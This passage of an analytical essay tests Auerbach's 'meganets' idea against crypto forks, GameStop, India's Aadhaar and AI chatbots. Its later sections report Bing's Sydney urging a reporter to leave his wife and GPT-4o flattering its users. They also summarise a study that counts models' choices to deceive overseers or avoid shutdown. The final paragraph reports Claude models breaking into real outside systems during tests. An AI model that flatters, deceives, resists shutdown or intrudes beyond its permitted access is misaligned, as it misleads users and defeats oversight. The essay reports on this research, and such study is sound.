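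Size alone doesn't prevent a change of rules, either. Ethereum was worth nearly $200 billion on September 15, 2022, when it replaced mining with a system in which people put up ether as a deposit for the right to approve blocks, and lose some of it if they cheat. The change cut the network's electricity use by more than 99% and made the miners' expensive equipment useless for Ethereum. Some miners kept a copy of the old system going, but it attracted little money. Developers had prepared for years and had run the new system alongside the old one since 2020, which they wouldn't have time to do in an emergency.

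On February 21, 2025, thieves stole about 400,000 ether, worth nearly $1.5 billion, from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The FBI blamed North Korea. The thieves had tampered with the web page Bybit's staff used to approve transfers, tricking them into approving a transaction that handed over control of the funds. Some prominent industry figures called for Ethereum to reverse the theft, as it had reversed one in 2016. Developers refused, and no fork took place.

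They had practical reasons as well as principles. The DAO's ether had not moved for weeks, but Bybit's began moving almost at once. Ethereum had also become connected to many other networks and businesses by then. If somebody had sold ether for dollars after the theft, a reversal would have returned the ether to the seller, who would also have kept the dollars. Within two weeks, Bybit's chief executive said that the thieves had converted most of what they stole into bitcoin and that only about 3% was frozen. Bybit survived by borrowing and buying enough ether to replace what it had lost.

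Three months later, participants in a smaller network did get much of their stolen money back. On May 22, a thief took about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on a blockchain called Sui, by exploiting a faulty overflow check, a flaw similar to the Bitcoin bug of 2010. The thief moved about $60 million to Ethereum. Sui has only a little over 100 validators, the operators who approve transactions, and they froze the remaining $162 million by refusing to process anything from the thief's accounts. Validators with about 91% of the voting power then voted for a software change that would move the money without the thief's consent.

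The Sui case fits Auerbach's rule about near-unanimity, but his explanation is incomplete. Sui was much larger and richer than Bitcoin was in 2010. Like the early Bitcoin developers, though, its validators were few enough to act within hours, while most of the money was still within reach. The drawback is that any group that can vote to confiscate a thief's money can also confiscate someone else's. Auerbach told Sklar that he expected institutions to build their own controls into cryptocurrencies.

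### GameStop

GameStop is a useful comparison because the stock market has had regulators and formal controls for generations. The company, an American chain of video game stores, was losing business to downloads. The Congressional Research Service's *GameStop-Related Market Volatility* records that GameStop's shares fell to $2.57 in April 2020 and recovered to $18.84 by the end of that year. Many hedge funds were selling the stock short, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. Small investors on the Reddit forum WallStreetBets encouraged one another to buy, some because they thought the company was undervalued and some because they wanted to hurt the funds.

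Secondary accounts of what followed are unreliable. Law & Liberty reports that the price rose 1,500% overnight, and *Interview with David Auerbach and Review of 'Meganets'* reports that it went from $17 to $500. The SEC (2021), the US stock market regulator, published better figures in a staff report that October. According to Harty's (2021) summary in *GameStop report from SEC sheds new light on meme stock mania*, the price rose about 2,700% from its low on January 8 to its high of $483 on January 28, then fell more than 86% by the end of the first week of February. The number of accounts trading the shares grew from about 10,000 to almost 900,000.

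In a short squeeze, short sellers who are losing money may buy shares to limit their losses, which pushes the price up further and hurts the remaining short sellers. The SEC's staff found that such purchases probably contributed to GameStop's rise at times, but were only a small part of the buying. They concluded that "positive sentiment" had kept the price up for weeks.

A group of academics disputed this in *An Academic Critique of the SEC's GameStop Report* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022). SEC staff had estimated short positions from trades made since December 24, 2020, so they missed positions that funds had opened earlier. The academics found signs that short sellers did a significant part of the buying, and that options dealers also bought shares to protect themselves. Options are contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price. But the academics lacked the confidential records needed to measure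 either effect. The dispute supports Auerbach's description of these systems as opaque, since experts still disagreed about the cause a year later.

He told Koetsier that there was no explicit collusion, only people coordinating through a network in a way that hadn't been possible before. But the crowd had help. Catheline (2022) notes that several hedge funds joined in and made large profits, and that Elon Musk publicized the forum to his followers on January 26.

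A demand for collateral interrupted the rise. When customers buy shares, their broker has to deposit money with a clearing house, which guarantees the trade until the shares and cash change hands. At the time, that took two days. At 5:11 a.m. on January 28, Robinhood, a broker popular with small investors, received an automated notice that it was about $3 billion short of the required collateral. Within hours, Robinhood and several other brokers stopped customers from buying GameStop, while still letting them sell. The shares closed that day at $193.60, down 44.3%, according to *The Chairwoman's Staff Report on the January 2021 Meme Stock Event* (2022), by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee.

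Many customers believed that hedge funds had persuaded the brokers to restrict trading. Neither the SEC's staff nor the congressional investigation found evidence of that. The Democratic majority's staff on the House Financial Services Committee concluded that Robinhood would have defaulted if the clearing house hadn't waived the largest part of its bill. The restrictions saved the brokers, as intended, but were a crude and short-lived way of controlling GameStop's price. Brokers loosened them the next day, and the price jumped again before collapsing in early February. Catheline records that it was back near $350 by March 10.

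Auerbach said in *Interview with David Auerbach and Review of 'Meganets'* that the SEC couldn't stop people from driving up prices without running "a complete police state", and that slowing things down doesn't work for stock trading. Both claims are too strong. American exchanges automatically pause trading in a share for five minutes when its price moves too far too fast, and they did so repeatedly with GameStop. The SEC can also suspend trading in a share for up to ten days. In February 2021 it did this to 15 small companies that had attracted suspicious attention on social media, but not to GameStop. The review's statement that the SEC admitted to having lost control also doesn't match the staff report, which treated disagreement about a company's worth as a normal part of setting its price.

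The number of people who had to agree to an intervention varied widely. Blizzard could change its game alone, and any broker could stop its own customers from buying GameStop shares. The SEC could have halted trading in the stock for everyone. Ethereum's developers could only publish new software and hope that others would install it.

### Could a crypto crash spread?

Auerbach's biggest worry about money is that trouble in cryptocurrencies will spread to the rest of the economy. He told Koetsier in 2023 that a crash like the one in 2008 was possible, and that a bailout might be impossible because governments would have to give money to "all sorts of random players". The currencies Terra and Luna and the exchange FTX had collapsed the year before. Customers and investors lost tens of billions of dollars, but the collapses had little effect on the wider economy.

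In March 2023, trouble spread the other way, from a bank to a cryptocurrency. Silicon Valley Bank failed while holding $3.3 billion that backed USDC, a "stablecoin" supposed to be worth exactly one dollar, and the coin fell below 90 cents. It recovered after the US government guaranteed all the bank's deposits. The government was protecting the banking system, but it also rescued a cryptocurrency, so a bailout is more possible than Auerbach thought.

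The crash of October 10, 2025 was a clearer example of the feedback he fears. President Trump threatened a new 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and prices of stocks and cryptocurrencies fell. Many crypto traders had borrowed to make bigger bets. When their losses reached a limit, exchanges automatically closed their positions, which pushed prices down and triggered more closures. Exchanges closed more than $19 billion of bets in about a day, and Bitcoin dropped from around $122,000 to around $105,000. Crypto has no equivalent of the rule that can halt trading on all American stock exchanges at once. Still, the damage was mostly limited to the crypto traders, and US stocks regained more than half of their loss on the next trading day.

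A crash may be more likely to reach everyone else through stablecoins. Their issuers hold well over $100 billion in US government debt, and a US law passed in July 2025 requires them to back their coins with safe assets of this kind. That makes each coin more trustworthy, but if enough holders wanted their dollars back at once, the issuers would have to sell a lot of that debt quickly.

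## Aadhaar and AI chatbots

India's Aadhaar identity system and a chatbot such as ChatGPT have little in common except that each has a central operator. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), a government agency, can change the Aadhaar database and has a say in who may consult it. OpenAI can alter or withdraw the model behind ChatGPT. Neither operator has to win over independent miners, as Bitcoin's developers did. Auerbach still counts both systems as meganets, so they test how broadly the concept applies.

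### One number for many services

Aadhaar is a 12-digit number that the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) issues to residents after recording their fingerprints, irises and faces. India created it in 2009 because fraud and black markets were diverting subsidies meant for the poor, according to an overview from the University of Washington. To check someone's identity, a shop or bank sends UIDAI the person's number with a new fingerprint or face scan. UIDAI compares the scan with the one on file and answers yes or no.

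Each service keeps its own records under the same Aadhaar number. The Caravan's *The New Oil* reports that people came to need Aadhaar for food aid, cooking-gas subsidies, phone connections, government exams, banking and tax filing, among other things.

Auerbach worries about these attachments. In a passage that Law & Liberty quotes, he writes that no other form of ID has "the ability to grow limitlessly" as more services connect to it. He told Sklar that the government records little beyond the biometrics, while private companies attach more and more data to the number. When something goes wrong, officials like to blame a private company, and he thinks they are mostly right. But a local fault can now spread through everything that uses the number. He compares Aadhaar to a single ID combining an American's Social Security number, driver's license and benefits card, which would be convenient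 unless somebody stole it.

Leaks have given his argument some support. In January 2018, a reporter for the Indian newspaper The Tribune paid 500 rupees, about $8, for a login that gave access to the name, address and phone number behind any Aadhaar number. UIDAI denied that any biometrics had leaked. A week later, it announced that people could give out a temporary 16-digit number instead of their real one. It would also give each company a different code for the same customer, so companies couldn't combine their records by matching codes. These measures were aggregate control, since they weakened the links between databases without anyone inspecting the data, but they couldn't remove the numbers companies had already collected.

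Aadhaar has little of the feedback that is supposed to define a meganet, though. One person's fingerprint check doesn't change how the system treats the next person, whereas on Facebook one user's viewing affects what others see. The danger Auerbach describes is more like a power cut, in which many things fail together because they share a supply. Aadhaar's growth does involve a slower feedback loop, because each service that accepts the number makes it more useful and encourages the next service to ask for it.

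### Food rations in Jharkhand

The best evidence about Aadhaar's errors comes from Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India. In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) studied what happened when the state began checking fingerprints before handing out subsidized food. The state introduced the checks in stages from 2016, in random order across 132 areas with about 15 million recipients, so the researchers could compare areas with the checks to areas that did not yet have them.

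The checks by themselves didn't measurably reduce theft, because a shopkeeper could still hand over less grain than the machine recorded. The average household received about as much food as before. But nearly a quarter of households had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card beforehand, and the value of their rations fell by about 10%.

In July 2017, the state started using the machines' records to calculate how much grain each shop should have left and deducted that amount from its next delivery. The grain was often gone, so customers went short. Theft fell sharply, but genuine recipients bore between a fifth and a third of the cut in supplies. At some point during the reforms, 1.5 to 2 million legitimate recipients lost access to benefits.

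The state was also cancelling the ration cards of supposed "ghosts", people who didn't exist. The Wire reported that the researchers found close to 88% of the cancelled cards belonged to genuine households.

The economist Jean Drèze and his colleagues thought Muralidharan and his co-authors had been too kind to the reforms. In their reply, published by Ideas for India, they called the outcome "pain without gain" and argued that the short-lived deductions didn't change that. The two groups disagree about whether the reduction in theft was worth the hardship. Either way, the harm came from rules that officials had chosen and could drop, as they dropped the deductions within months.

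Officials lacked fine-grained control. They couldn't tell from the records whether a failed check meant fraud, a bad connection or a laborer with worn fingertips. Muralidharan and colleagues have since recommended an offline fallback, so that a person whose fingerprint fails can still collect food. This would let some fraud through, but no one would have to diagnose each failure.

### A court limit and its reversal

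India's Supreme Court made the most serious attempt to restrict Aadhaar. In September 2018, four of five judges upheld its use for welfare and income tax. But the court struck down compulsory links to bank accounts and phone numbers, along with the part of Section 57 of the Aadhaar Act that had let private companies use the system.

Parliament changed the law in 2019 so that banks and phone companies could use Aadhaar again if customers agreed. Further rules followed in 2020, and Biometric Update describes the government's 2025 rules as complementing them. The Ministry of Electronics & IT's *Notification of Aadhaar Authentication for Good Governance* (2025) extended access to private companies in areas such as online shopping, travel, hospitality and health. A company must apply to a government department and explain what it wants to do. UIDAI examines the application, and the ministry decides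 whether to approve it.

Companies regained much of the access that the court had taken away in its 2018 judgment. PWOnlyIAS's *Aadhaar Authentication for Good Governance Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025), a guide for civil service candidates, states that the new rules go directly against that judgment, but the conflict is less direct because Parliament had amended the law in between.

UIDAI's chairman, Neelkanth Mishra, said in September 2026 that Aadhaar was handling about 100 million identity checks a day for more than 600 organizations, and that he was "surprised" by how fast its use had grown, according to IANS's *UIDAI prepares Aadhaar infrastructure for 300 million daily authentications* (2026). If even 1% of those checks wrongly rejected someone, there would be about a million wrongful rejections a day. UIDAI is also considering Aadhaar checks outside India, according to Business Standard's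 *Aadhaar prepares to scale authentications to 300 million a day* (2026).

Auerbach predicted this kind of growth, but it isn't evidence that the government has lost control of the system, because the government wrote the rules for admitting new companies and could stop approving them. It has less control over how people use the card. In June 2026, the Supreme Court asked for the government's response to a petition complaining that schools, property registries and election officials accept Aadhaar as proof of age, residence or even citizenship. Press Trust of India's *SC seeks Centre, States’ response on Aadhaar as identity proof* (2026) quotes the petition's point that under the Aadhaar Act the number isn't evidence of citizenship or domicile.

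UIDAI is also trying to change the habit of collecting copies of the card. By November 2026 it had signed up 300 organizations for offline verification, which should reduce paper copies in circulation, according to The Pioneer's *UIDAI onboards 300 offline verification seeking entities* (2026).

A second case that month concerned a defect in UIDAI's own software. Many blind and partially sighted people can't complete the face check without help, which can shut them out of pensions, rations and banking. Mohanty (2026), in *SC warns Centre, UIDAI of contempt over lack of accessible Aadhaar authentication*, reported that the Supreme Court threatened officials with contempt proceedings unless they produced a detailed plan and a fixed timetable. The lawyer who brought the case told the judges that their earlier orders had produced no workable solution. UIDAI has been slow to fix the fault, even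 though it knows what the fault is and whom it affects, and the problem isn't moving too fast to follow.

### Whether such systems are inevitable

Auerbach expects other governments to build systems like Aadhaar. He argues that only a government can guarantee who somebody is, and writes that "Big Brother can't be stopped", so people should spend their time making him a little incompetent. Kristian objects in The New Atlantis that he gives up very early. She accepts that people can't opt out of Aadhaar as they can quit Facebook, and that no one has the final say over it as Zuckerberg does at Facebook. But she thinks voters in the West, especially in the United States, might refuse such a system for these reasons.

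India is a weak example for her because it is a democracy and built Aadhaar anyway. Britain and Jamaica are better examples. Britain abolished its national identity cards in 2010 and destroyed the database behind them. In 2019, Jamaica's Supreme Court struck down a compulsory biometric ID law, relying partly on the opinion of the one Indian judge who had wanted to strike down Aadhaar.

It isn't clear that Auerbach applies his definition consistently to government systems. Publicity for his book lists China's Social Credit System as a meganet, and Kristian also calls it one. (Despite its reputation, the system doesn't give every citizen a national score. Much of it consists of blacklists, such as one of people who haven't obeyed court judgments.) But Law & Liberty reports that Auerbach contrasts the Chinese system with Aadhaar and says the Chinese one isn't built on the meganet model, because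 its censors sit outside the systems they monitor, which limits feedback. If limited feedback disqualifies the Chinese system, it should count against Aadhaar too.

### What people put into chatbots

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that learns from an enormous amount of text to predict which words come next. Auerbach told Koetsier in 2023 that the actions of many people, rather than the chatbot's programmers or "some brain inside the AI", therefore determine what it produces.

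His main example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney. In February 2023, it wrote fantasies about obtaining nuclear codes and urged a reporter to leave his wife. Auerbach told The Free Press that it could produce such fantasies only because people had "seeded" it with their own nightmares about AI. He also saw a feedback loop, in which journalists write articles about the frightening chatbot and the next model is trained on them.

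Microsoft responded within days by limiting each conversation to five exchanges, because the strangest behavior tended to appear in long ones. The limit was much like the damping measures Auerbach recommends, and it didn't require Microsoft to predict what Sydney would write.

A language model also differs from a social media feed, which adjusts to users continually, because a company trains the model and fixes its contents before releasing it. A conversation can affect the next model only if the company trains on it, and an article about Sydney can do so only if the company includes it in the training text. Companies can't read everything they include, but they decide when to train a new model and can filter the text they use.

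In his summary of the book, Auerbach writes that nobody could check whether everything in ChatGPT's training data is true, and that people who ask OpenAI to stop the chatbot's false answers, or "hallucinations," overestimate how much control the company has. He told Sklar that chatbots invent court cases because they have no conception of true and false.

Companies can make chatbots' false answers much rarer, though none has eliminated them. In September 2025, OpenAI compared two of its small models on a set of difficult factual questions. The older one answered nearly all of them and got 75% wrong, while the newer one declined to answer about half and got 26% wrong. They gave almost the same share of correct answers, 24% and 22%, so the drop in errors came from declining more questions. OpenAI didn't need to check every fact in the training data to achieve this.

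### The flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI accidentally released a model that flattered its users, partly because of the users' own feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that after a model has learned from text, the company has it answer sample questions and scores the answers on several measures, such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. Training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. For an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, OpenAI added a score based on how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. People sometimes prefer to hear that they are right. The company believes that the new score, combined with other changes, weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

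A small change in the scoring can have a large effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.7 on quality and 0.5 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.5 on quality and 0.9 with users. If users' opinions count for 30% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.64 to 0.62. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.66 to 0.62, and training starts to push the model toward flattery.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. The updated model praised poor ideas and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

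Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that it was "concerning" to see the company release a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones it wanted. OpenAI had already instructed the model in its published guidelines not to flatter people, but it had no specific test for flattery. Some expert testers felt before the release that the model was slightly off. The company overruled them because its automatic tests had good results and a small group of trial users liked the update. OpenAI failed to predict the behavior, as Auerbach would expect, but it had been warned, and it reversed the update within days.

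Withdrawing the model altogether proved harder. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users protested that they had lost a companion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that removing old models suddenly had been "a mistake", as Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reported, and the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, when only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day, according to OpenAI (2026). Auerbach had anticipated such attachment, telling Koetsier in 2023 that there was "absolutely no limit" to how attached people could get to such programs.

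### Do stories about bad AI make AI worse?

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested Auerbach's idea that frightening stories about AI influence the next model. They trained four versions of a small language model from scratch, changing only the text about AI. One version was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most material about AI filtered out. For the other two, they added millions of invented documents to the ordinary text, making up about 1% of the total. The documents showed AI systems behaving badly in one version's training data and well in the other's.

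They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions. One action in each was misaligned, meaning it went against what the people in charge of the AI wanted, for example by deceiving them or avoiding a shutdown. The invented documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

| What the model read | Misaligned choices, first set | Misaligned choices, second set |
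|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The results support Auerbach's basic point, because removing text about AI made the model choose the misaligned action less often. But the frightening stories had a smaller effect than he might have expected. They raised the rate from 45% to 51% in familiar situations and not at all in new ones. Guessing would produce 50%, so the increase may not mean that the model had developed much of a tendency to misbehave.

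Companies also train models further before releasing them. Tice and colleagues trained all four versions in the same way to act as assistants and instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The version first trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the version first trained on text about well-behaved AI. Oddly, the version first trained on extra stories about bad AI now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to train away.

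Auerbach proposed selecting and filtering training data more carefully as a remedy for AI. Filtering did help in this experiment, but adding good examples helped far more, and most of the benefit remained when the researchers added them only in the last tenth of the initial training. An operator could therefore counteract the web's stories about AI without removing them. Doing so lowered scores on seven tests of general ability by an average of two to four percentage points. But the models were tiny by current standards, and they were tested on choosing between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well through a long task.

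### Crowds and capable machines

Auerbach's low opinion of chatbots affected which dangers he took seriously. He told The Free Press that he had got ChatGPT to claim that five wasn't a prime number, called this "babbling", and concluded that it didn't understand what it was saying. That reasonably described some of its mistakes in 2023, but it is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, was proved with AI in the same month.

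A program that checks proofs rejects any step that doesn't follow, however fluent the writing. Someone could still insist that a model understands nothing because it isn't conscious, but a lack of understanding in that sense doesn't imply that the model can't reason. Auerbach needed that implication to treat chatbots mainly as reflections of the crowd.

*Interview with David Auerbach and Review of 'Meganets'* quotes Auerbach's argument in the book that the real threat to human self-determination is the collective impulses of people organized by "fairly rote computation", not "superpowerful AI". He had good examples of what crowds could do with simple software, and in 2023 nobody could point to an AI system that had caused comparable trouble by itself. He thought it more likely that AI would misrepresent the world and so persuade a human to do something terrible.

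Individual models have since become dangerous on their own. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes Claude models that broke into real outside systems during tests and pursued their tasks recklessly, discounting evidence that the systems were real. Auerbach's remedies for crowds wouldn't have prevented this. Slowing the spread of a post works because the post needs thousands of people to pass it on, but a model can break into a computer without anyone sharing what it does.
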